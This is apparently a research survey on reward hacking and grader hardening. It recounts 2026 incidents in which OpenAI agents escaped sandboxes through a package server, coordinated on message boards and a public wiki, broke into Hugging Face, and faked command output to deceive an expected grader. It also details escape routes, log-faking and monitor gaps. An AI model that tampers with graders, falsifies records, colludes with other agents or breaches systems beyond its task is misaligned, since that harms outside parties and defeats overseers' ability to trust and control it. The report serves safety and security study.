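| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% → 2% | 64% → 44% | 93% → 91% |

Much of the improvement came from the separate sandbox. On KernelBench, where the researchers also moved the timing measurement out of the submitted program's reach, this step alone reduced Opus 5's success rate without the grader's code from 93% to 3%. On Terminal Bench it reduced the rate from 70% to 30%, and the loop then lowered it to 12%. With the loop but no separate sandbox, Opus 5 still succeeded in 82% of attempts that followed published exploits, compared with 5% under the full method.

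Repeated rounds of attack and repair worked better than a single large repair. In one comparison, the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks on each task and addressed them together. Opus 5, able to read the repaired grader, still cheated successfully in 83% of attempts when the repairs had to pass the three checks, and in 73% when they did not. With the full loop, the rate was 63%. A repair can introduce a new weakness, or leave one that only becomes visible once the easier exploit is gone, so the hacker has to attack the repaired grader as well.

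### Whether weaker models can harden graders against stronger ones

These results support the claim that a weaker model can protect a grader against a stronger one if the weaker model has more information. Luna could read the grader's code while hardening Terminal Bench, whereas the stronger models initially attacked without seeing it. When the researchers removed this advantage, Opus 5's success rate against the finished grader rose from 12% to 26%.

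Giving the stronger attacker the grader's code removes most of the protection. With that access, Opus 5 cheated in 63% of attempts on the hardened Terminal Bench graders and found at least one exploit in three tries on 72% of the tasks. The weaker models had found enough flaws to make the remaining ones hard to discover without seeing the grader.

Whether that is sufficient for training depends on what the agent can learn about the grader. A model in RL usually cannot read the grader, but each score gives the training algorithm some information about what the grader accepts. Three tries by an attacker cannot show what a model would find over thousands of rewarded episodes. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues left RL on hardened graders for future work, so the effect of their repairs on training is still unknown.

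Another limitation is that the experiment included only tasks that Luna, the weaker model, could solve, because the loop otherwise could not check that honest solutions still passed. The excluded tasks are the ones a developer most needs for training a stronger model, and the ones where models probably have the strongest incentive to cheat.

### How a rare exploit spreads in training

Training runs contain so many episodes that even a very unlikely exploit will probably appear. If a model finds it with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent episodes is

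1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

An exploit that appears on average once in 10,000 episodes (p = 0.0001) has a chance of 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, of appearing at least once in 10,000 episodes. Over 50,000 episodes, the chance is more than 99%.

Here n counts only the episodes in which the exploit would work. If the flaw affects one task and the model attempts that task 16 times, the chance of discovery is 0.16%. If the flaw is in a grader shared by 10,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each give 160,000 opportunities, and discovery is almost certain. Developers should therefore harden shared grading software first, which is also where the loop worked best.

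By the same formula, Gemini's zero successes in 49 attacks on the hardened KernelBench grader rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 6%. An exploit that worked once in 10,000 tries would go undetected in such a test more than 99% of the time. The researchers had asked the model to cheat, which makes exploits more likely than in ordinary training, but 49 attempts are still very few compared with the number in a training run.

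Once an exploit appears, reward can make it common. Suppose, for illustration, that an exploit starts out succeeding in 0.01% of episodes and that each rewarded success doubles that rate. The first success takes 10,000 episodes on average, the second another 5,000, the third another 2,500, and so on. After 12 successes, the rate has reached 41%, in just under 20,000 episodes on average. About half of those episodes pass before the first success, so no one could have seen the exploit during that time.

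In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 RL runs in which small Qwen models made more than 19 million attempts at programming problems with deliberate loopholes. For each run, they noted the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts. Runs reached this point sooner when the model made more attempts per problem or when the problems were ordered from easy to hard, but not always when the model cheated more at the start. A developer therefore can't judge the danger only by how often a model cheats before training.

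They also built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how cheating spreads, then predicts what will happen in a larger run. Its median prediction was off by about 11%. When they used it to choose the order of the problems, training lasted almost twice as long before cheating took over. The delay gives engineers more time to find an exploit but does not remove it. The simulator also needs earlier runs in which the exploit has already appeared.

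Partial hardening similarly delays the first exploit. Reducing the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, as in Thaman's benchmark, would make the average wait for the first exploit about eight times as long. That may be enough time for a short run to finish first, but not a long one.

### Rejected solutions, lost tools and upkeep

Stricter graders also reject good work. In the June experiment, Gemini's honest success on Terminal Bench fell from 76% to 65% after hardening. For example, on a task to debug a statistical program, the fixer added a check that compared the program's internal calculations with a reference. The check stopped agents from falsely reporting success, but it also rejected valid programs that used a slightly different method.

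In training, a rejected honest solution gets the same score as a failure, so the model may learn to avoid a method that works and to favour any exploit that remains. The checks added in October reduced this problem considerably. Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal Bench was 91% with them and 71% without. But on SETA, Gemini's honest success rate dropped by 8 percentage points even with the checks.

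Hardening can also take away tools that programmers normally use. During training for *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a system for training agents with RL, agents used version histories and several download methods to obtain the original source code. In response, the developers disabled Git and blocked all network connections except those to approved services. This is more thorough than Qwen's blocker, but an agent trained this way gets no practice using a project's history to understand a bug or looking up current documentation. The right choice depends on whether the task needs those tools, because blocking tools it needs makes the task less realistic and may make it impossible.

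The direct burden in time and money is moderate. Atinafu and Cohen's protected evaluation made episodes about 25% to 31% longer when agents edited the code. Recorded model fees for the October loop averaged $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some of the checks. The Qwen team had generated about 800,000 programming tasks for its February model. Hardening that many tasks separately at the Terminal Bench price would cost about $1.2 million, although shared repairs could lower the total.

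Hardening has to be repeated, because a new model may exploit a weakness that an earlier one ignored. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. Among tasks that all the compared Anthropic models passed, the share with confirmed cheating was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for Claude Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

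The next models reversed the trend, with rates of 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Test conditions varied, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the models, but they suggest that cheating need not keep increasing with capability. A test in which a model does not cheat also does not prove that the environment is secure, because a later model may try what this one did not.

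Luo and colleagues also found that, in three tasks they repaired, blocking a recorded exploit stopped the old attack but left another route to the protected answer, much as Qwen's models could still find fixes online after the team had removed them from the sandbox. The researchers therefore ran new attempts after each repair and checked both how the agent had passed and whether an honest solution was still possible. No attempt against the final repairs reached the protected answers.

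Some developers now do this work as part of training. Luo and colleagues report that the developers of MiMo-V2.6 use an agent to search prepared environments for leaks by trying known exploits and looking for new ones. DeepSeek restricted access to files and networks after its agents looked for answers in unintended places, and stresses that hardening has to continue as models improve. The same kinds of leak still turn up in new projects. In November 2026, *Maco-RL* (2026) reported that models had earned rewards by copying finished code from version histories and leftover build folders. The developers removed these histories and folders after finding the cheating in early training and evaluation runs.

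## May to July 2026: OpenAI's infrastructure is breached, patched and breached again

A repair is little evidence that a system is secure until someone attacks it again. After OpenAI's own agents took control of the package server that supplied their sandboxes with software, OpenAI repaired it on July 5 and 6, 2026, and restarted its evaluations on July 7. Within hours, agents were using the rebuilt server to reach the internet. They went on to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and later gained administrator access to one of the clusters of machines OpenAI uses for research.

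### A message board on the package server

The sequence began with broken training tasks. In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release, and many of their environments had no internet access. On May 8 one agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It could not open them, so the task was unintentionally impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server, one of the few services it could contact. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

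Four days later, an agent with a similar task needed a protein database file that its sandbox could not reach. The sandboxes were supposed to be separate, but they all shared a server, and the shared login that agents used to install software also let them leave files there without breaking in. The agent reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own.

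On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, as well as some cases of forbidden internet access.

A month later, on June 26, agents gained administrator access to the server. They were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to use a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof that it broke in. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against dangerous hacking to measure the most that its models could do. The agents created two administrator accounts, and by June 29 they could run their own commands on the server.

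### An alert, an outage and a repair

On June 27, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package server to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run, and the agents kept their access for another week.

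Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. While investigating the outage the next day, responders found an unauthorized account and other evidence that someone had gained administrator access. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 OpenAI had built a replacement, stopped giving new workloads the shared login, blocked the route by which agents had become administrators and restricted the requests agents could make. The rebuild also erased the message board.

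On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. But blocking the old kind of attempt was only weak evidence that other routes were closed. Luo and colleagues tested each of their benchmark repairs with new attempts by agents before relying on it. OpenAI's account describes no such test before the evaluations resumed on July 7.

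### The second breach

The earliest run that outside investigators later examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server. Later that day, they started a new message board using a different function of the server. This function required only the permissions needed to install software, so the July repairs did not affect it.

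| Date | What agents reached |
|---|---|
| July 8 | The public internet and a new message board |
| July 9 | The virtual machines around two sandboxes, and a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service |
| July 10 | Credentials for 14 Hugging Face user accounts, which were exposed in a public dataset |
| July 11–12 | Hugging Face's production servers and credentials, with administrator-level access to a cluster |
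| July 13 | Four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and administrator access to OpenAI's package server again |
| July 19 | Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys |

On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct connection to the internet, but the agent then got out through the package server. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. In all, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

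Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents were responsible.

On July 19 agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. They used these to become administrators of the server again, and then took over OpenAI's cluster. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Over the following hours they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected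 the two incidents.

### Why the repair failed

The July repair closed the route that responders had found, but the server had other flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about. Those flaws were dangerous because OpenAI still let every sandbox contact the server, which had internet access. After the second breach, OpenAI removed the server from this environment.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart, so one of them was likely to find a remaining flaw. For illustration, if 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − e^(−4), or about 98%. To reduce this to 5%, OpenAI would have to make the flaw about 78 times harder to find. If the agents cannot communicate, about four get out on average. With a message board, the first to succeed can tell all the others.

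That is why it mattered that responders had not understood the agents' coordination. A team at OpenAI had seen the message board in use in late May, and the responders to the June alert had identified it too. But OpenAI says the leaders of the July response didn't know about the board or how significant the communication between agents was. They dealt with a compromised server, and erased the board only as a side effect of rebuilding that server. If they had known that agents in separate runs were sharing discoveries, they would have had reason to stop those runs from writing to any common service, whatever login it required.

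The repair also did not change the model. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the July activity while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. So by the time the model's agents encountered the new server, training had already rewarded some of them for getting around such barriers.

### What training had rewarded

To find out how the behaviour arose, OpenAI used monitors to search the reasoning, actions and outputs from past training runs. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around their tasks. They looked for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools.

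In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and set its "updated" time to a particular date and hour. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment and gained full control of the machine, which let it change the time. It received a positive reward that no honest attempt could have earned.

The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant during the run, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of other training tasks that reward agents for working together through an official tool. An agent without that tool would leave a note somewhere, often as a reminder to itself, and other agents would find it and infer that they could use the same place to collaborate.

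This is unusually direct evidence that large-scale training can strengthen the habits behind a break-in, but it does not show how much the training contributed to this one. OpenAI's chart of probing covers part of a single run, and the company reports no comparison with a model trained in repaired environments. It says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, so the behaviour was not confined to one experimental model.

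Missing safeguards also contributed. OpenAI already ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The agents also lacked the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers' agents use. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding the prompt and software reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Instructions had a far smaller effect on o3's cheating in METR's fine-tuning task. But OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and an agent's behaviour under a customer's prompt is weak evidence of what it will do in training or in a test of its full hacking ability.

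### A general cheat within hours

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents behaved. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

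The agent that started the board had an impossible task. The program it was meant to attack discarded the faulty code's output, so no attack through that fault could retrieve the flag. The agent posted a request for ideas, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested that anyone could calculate the flags from public information about the benchmark. Another agent then retrieved a real flag from its target program and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. The group now had a cheat that gave the right answer to every task, including the impossible ones.

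The agents did not simply submit these answers, because they concluded that a grader would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. Their instructions said they would fail if they used anything except the specified security flaw, and the ExploitGym paper describes a check for this. Agents that had already seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to notice that it appeared too early.

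Most of the activity on the board from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face went into making a cheat look like an honest solution. The agents worked on three approaches:

| Approach | What agents achieved by July 13 | What they did not achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the target program for an easier version | Built modified versions and stored them on the package server | Getting a test to load one |
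| Falsify the record of their actions | Faked the output of some commands in at least 96 transcripts, all in small tests | Erasing earlier evidence of cheating |
| Learn about the grader and interfere with it | Discovered the beginning of the command that starts it | A general way to deceive it |

All three approaches were attempts at reward tampering, since they targeted the grader or the evidence that the agents expected it to use. Calculating the flag was only answer theft, a milder kind of cheating. The agents moved on to tampering because they thought answer theft would not pass.

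### How the agents worked together

One agent coordinated much of this work. It had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. It also arranged for other agents to recruit those with nearly exhausted budgets for experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks. In one early test, an agent volunteered to try to force its own container to reset and announced the attempt to the board. It never reported back, and its transcript ends just after the experiment.

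Such behaviour is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Some volunteers believed they were already poisoned and had little to lose, but others wrote that they were helping their "peers" or "the collective". A researcher at OpenAI suggested that training agents to collaborate might have produced this. Penalty calculations for a single agent would not predict it, because an agent that expects to fail anyway may still take risks if the result could help hundreds of others cheat.

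The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to deceive the grader. Agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, or code that would reveal how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. It labeled the grader as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

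This changes the account OpenAI (2026) gave on July 21, when it said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. OpenAI's August technical report still describes agents looking for solutions online, although its summary from the same day also explains their concern with the grader. Protecting the answers better would not have removed the main motive for the attack, because the agents already had the answers.

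Most agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. Of the 533 active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined in anyway. A few refused, and one blocked a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect some outside process ended the runs but do not know why. By the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, activity had fallen sharply.

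### A check that OpenAI's grader did not make

OpenAI's version of the grader checked only whether the submitted flag was correct and never read the transcripts. An agent could have submitted its calculated flag on the first night and received full marks, so the days of further work could not have improved its score. OpenAI calls this "a failed metagame". Metagaming means reasoning about how training or testing software awards scores, in order to get a higher one.

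The episode revealed that a public method gave the correct answer to every task, and that the grader did not distinguish this method from a real attack on the target program. Had the agents known this, they could have scored perfectly while showing almost nothing about the ability ExploitGym is supposed to measure.

It also complicates the case for stricter grading. The agents believed there was a second check, and this discouraged the simplest cheat, as a real check would have done. But they then tried to falsify their records, replace their targets and learn more about the grader, rather than give up or solve the tasks honestly. Adding the check they imagined would have made the score more accurate without making them less likely to attack. A developer who makes a grader harder to satisfy therefore also needs infrastructure that can withstand agents trying to get around the grader, especially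 when some tasks have no honest solution.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Across many attempts before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If 93% of the discussed tasks came from a group of 198 and 7% from the other 700, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

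(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The 198 unsolved tasks probably include some that are possible but very difficult. ExploitGym estimates that models cannot exploit roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs through the specified flaw, but it is often hard to establish this for a particular program.

Harder tasks also kept agents working longer, which gave them more time to find the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up. The share of its agents that used the board rose with how much they reasoned, and some were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy. The figures therefore cannot separate the effect of impossible tasks from that of long runs by persistent agents.

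Still, impossible tasks appear at each stage. The first attempt to misuse the package server in May came from an agent that could not open its files, the first request on the message board came from an agent that was missing a file, and an agent with an unsolvable ExploitGym task started the July board. This fits the penalty calculation for impossible tasks, where honest work never earns a reward. These were evaluations, so a high score would not have changed the model, but training had already shaped how it responded to such tasks.

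Removing the 198 tasks would probably have reduced the pressure to cheat, but it would also have removed the tasks best suited to showing that a new model had become more capable. The tasks also explain the start of the search better than its later course, because agents kept attacking Hugging Face long after they had a correct flag, and some joined for the group's benefit rather than their own. OpenAI has since begun training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

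### What the outside investigation could establish

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate and on what to leave out. Six of the questions were close to ones the investigators had published in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data the investigators saw came from July 7 or later. The agreed scope excluded the earlier misuse in training, how training had produced the behaviour, the takeover of OpenAI's cluster, the quality of the safeguards and the response to the alerts. The investigators could not test how the research model would act under other conditions because OpenAI had locked it away.

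The investigators' findings also depended on how much data they had. OpenAI first provided about 280 transcripts, which turned out to contain about 30% of the relevant activity. It later invited the investigators back twice and supplied a much fuller set. To test that set's completeness, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find who had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for another six. They did not discover until this third visit that agents had faked the output of commands.

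The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days on site, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes this reliance. The investigators ran the model on about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

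*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The blog Don't Worry About the Vase (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which it faulted for "a distinct lack of self-reflection" about decision making and safety culture. Those subjects were also outside the investigators' remit, so neither report explains why the on-call staff let the June run continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

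The investigation also had limited independence. OpenAI defined the period under study, supplied the data and could redact any non-public information except the investigation's general scope and terms. It limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in a private version, and removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI will also decide whether to invite outsiders after another incident.

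The investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from allowing such investigations. These concerns affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings. They took no payment apart from the credits, and say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so.

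Their report includes facts that reflect badly on OpenAI, such as the grader's missing check and the number of impossible tasks. The restrictions probably limited which questions the report could answer more than they distorted its answers. The evidence on the agents' motives and cooperation in July therefore has some outside support. OpenAI's own account is almost the only source for the reported rise in probing during training, the events of May and June, the takeover of the cluster and the reasons for the failed repair.

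## August to December 2026: Rebuilding security and monitoring around training

The July repair closed the one route that OpenAI's responders had found. In the design it published on August 26, the company assumes that agents will find others. Its technical report describes separate barriers meant to contain an agent that has already taken over a sandbox, a supporting service or a whole machine, perhaps through a previously unknown flaw.

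As emergency measures, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running on July 20 and temporarily denied the sandboxes in the affected environment any outbound connection. By July 25 it had also shut down the research model behind most of the attack, locked up its weights and stopped training models derived from it. These measures dealt with one set of agents, but the redesign also has to work against later models.

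### What each layer is for

The July sandboxes were containers, which share the core of an operating system with the host machine. A flaw in that core can let a program escape. Agents escaped from two sandboxes on July 9 and from a container belonging to the package server on July 19. OpenAI now requires high-risk and untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so an agent that takes full control of one still has to defeat the software that separates it from the host.

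Two network barriers then limit what the virtual machine can contact, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. If an agent disables the first, the second should still work. But a second barrier alone would not have prevented the July escape, because the agents bypassed the network controls through the package server. So OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes depend on. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, directly or indirectly.

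An agent with enough access can also change the network. After taking over a research cluster on July 19, agents created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. In the new design, gateways and separate firewalls enforce the rules, and further controls keep a compromised service from opening new connections.

Other measures are meant to detect break-ins. In early summer, agents had administrator access to the package server for more than a week before an outage led responders to it. OpenAI is adding sensors on the host machines and tripwires based on deception. A typical tripwire is a fake password that no honest task requires, which raises an alarm when anyone tries it. The July agents collected passwords and keys wherever they found them, so they would probably have set one off early. However, as Amodei and colleagues warned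 in 2016, a capable agent may recognise the trap.

OpenAI also uses its own models to attack the environment, and wants those attacks to run continuously. It did not describe any such attack in its account of the July repair. Even a thorough test goes out of date, because engineers keep adding services and changing permissions. As OpenAI points out, several unrelated changes made over days or weeks can combine to open a security gap.

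### When layers fail together

Suppose an agent must get past three barriers and has a 1 in 100 chance of beating each. If the barriers fail independently, the chance of beating all three is one in a million. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is about 2%.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent finds a single flaw that defeats all three. If c is the chance of finding such a flaw and p the chance of beating each barrier separately, the chance of escape is

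c + (1 − c)p³,

which is now about 1 in 1,000. On average, 20 of the 20,000 agents get out, although each barrier on its own is almost as strong as before.

Shared flaws are easy to create by accident. Two network barriers may run the same firewall software, be controlled by the same administrator account or use the same list of approved addresses. OpenAI's plan calls for independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack. Their independence depends on details like these, which outsiders cannot check from a published plan.

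Agents can also weaken the barriers by sharing notes. OpenAI's argument that a group of agents must get past all the independent controls simultaneously holds only if the group cannot save its progress. If each barrier takes 100 attempts on average, and each agent can start where the last one stopped, three barriers take about 300 attempts instead of a million. The agents of July 19 used saved progress to regain control of the package server, with keys that earlier agents had left there. The strength of the other layers therefore depends on keeping agents from leaving anything behind for one another.

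### Records that an agent cannot falsify

Graders and investigators rely on the record of an agent's actions to find out how it got its answer. OpenAI reported that none of the falsification attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, seems to contradict this when she says that the transcripts she and her colleagues studied include the ones with faked commands. More than a dozen agents had helped develop the technique for faking them, which in its final form could make any command look like any other.

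Both accounts may be true. OpenAI may have stored false output from the sandbox unaltered. In the calendar task, for example, an agent could overwrite the results file while the log shows it rereading the bug report.

The usual way to protect a stored log addresses only later changes. Each entry gets a short fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i),

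where e_i is the entry and H is a function that gives a completely different result if anything in its input changes. Altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the latest fingerprint is on a machine the agent cannot reach, the alteration shows. A false entry that was false from the start passes this check.

To catch that, a developer needs a record made outside the sandbox, such as the host machine's log of which programs ran or the network gateway's list of connections. OpenAI's new host sensors and its work on collecting security logs could provide both.

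During training, an agent can also earn reward by falsifying records. If a developer trained a model with the transcript check that the July agents expected, and the model could fake the transcript, a successful fake would earn the full reward and training would reinforce the faking. Developers therefore need to keep both the score and the evidence behind it in a channel that the agent cannot write to.

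Cotra says the July agents did not tamper with their written reasoning, so investigators could read an agent's plan to fake a command and then see a command and output that made no sense together. Host sensors would be a more dependable safeguard than written reasoning, because a model trained under enough pressure may stop writing such plans down.

### Monitoring more runs and stopping them sooner

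According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The July evaluations lacked this monitoring. On August 7, the company determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level of OpenAI's risk policy, and it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

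The monitoring system runs classifiers on the model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the available reasoning, the commands and the whole sequence of events. The investigators review only what the classifiers flag, so if the classifiers catch 90% of serious misconduct and the investigators recognise 90% of what they receive, the system catches 81%.

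OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, before this rule, the on-call staff had let the run continue. OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

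Outside testers who examined OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents reported in October that they had found gaps in it.

OpenAI claims the monitoring it had by late August would have caught the first relevant activity in July and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because agents reached the public internet about three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and many wrote openly about what they were doing.

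But OpenAI ran this test after its investigation had led it to improve its review methods to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If the deployed monitor benefited from that work, its success is weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of break-in. The claim also does not include a false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged every run would have passed the same test. With 20,000 agents, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 200 alerts, each with a 30-minute deadline. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

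### Read-only access that allowed writing

On September 4, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had used another message board, this time on the public internet. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reconstructs about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The agents first wrote to it on May 24 and stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a few edits on July 1 and 2. This was before the attack on Hugging Face, although the public learned of it afterwards. The researchers think a separate group of agents was responsible.

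The tasks were harmless and required an agent to look up the answers to a series of timed questions, usually five, with breaks to prepare for the next one. Agents used the wiki to share answers, useful links and ways around the limits of their sandboxes. Activity jumped on June 16, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. A volunteer moderator had been deleting pages since early June. Some agents noticed that the moderator was working in alphabetical order and made backup copies under names near the end of the alphabet.

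OpenAI had meant to let these agents read the internet without writing to it. Its network rule assumed that a request to read a page could not change anything, which was false on this wiki. Such a rule depends on how every permitted website handles requests, which the company does not control. OpenAI's technical report describes a similar failure on May 26, when agents in another experiment created a repository on Hugging Face through the service that was supposed to give them controlled access to web content.

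Adding more barriers that relied on the same assumption would not have helped, because both network layers could have inspected each request, classified it as read-only, and let it through. A stored copy of the web avoids the problem because agents can read it without contacting the real site.

Addresses linked to OpenAI began visiting the wiki on June 21, one day before the editing stopped. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* that the company had treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be covered in its research publications. This may have affected the July response. People at OpenAI had apparently seen separate agents turn a shared website into a message board two weeks before the evaluations resumed, yet the leaders of the July response did not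 understand the significance of the board on the package server.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, called the decision not to disclose the incident "a very, very bad call" and wants the law to require such disclosures. The criticism is fair. The wiki revealed no new ability, but it showed that agents would collaborate without permission on ordinary web searches, with no impossible hacking task to provoke them. Outside investigators could have used that evidence in August. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, and its new response plan lists unauthorised coordination between runs as a signal that may require escalation.

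### September 20: Quick to notice, slow to stop

The next incident tested the August safeguards on a live training run. An agent was trying to identify a person from biographical clues, using an offline store of web pages. One supporting service in its sandbox could still reach the internet, and the agent used it to contact an outside chatbot. The agent asked the chatbot 19 questions but never identified the person.

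CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* gives most of the times in this table. The 30-minute deadline follows from OpenAI's August rule.

| Time on September 20 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The chatbot's first answer reaches the agent |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises a top-priority alert |
| By 10:05 | A person acknowledges the alert |
| 10:32 | The 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm expires |
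| 12:34 | OpenAI stops the run |

The agent had outside access for 164 minutes. Detection took 12 minutes, and stopping the run took the other 152. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed, and staff were unsure whether to end it themselves. OpenAI had adopted its rule to settle this kind of doubt, but staff missed the deadline by two hours.

The result was better evidence that the monitor worked than the July reconstruction was, because the monitor caught a new kind of escape as it happened. But OpenAI then searched past runs and found other cases of outside access through the same service, which had not received the alert level they should have. The 12-minute detection may therefore have been one of the monitor's better results.

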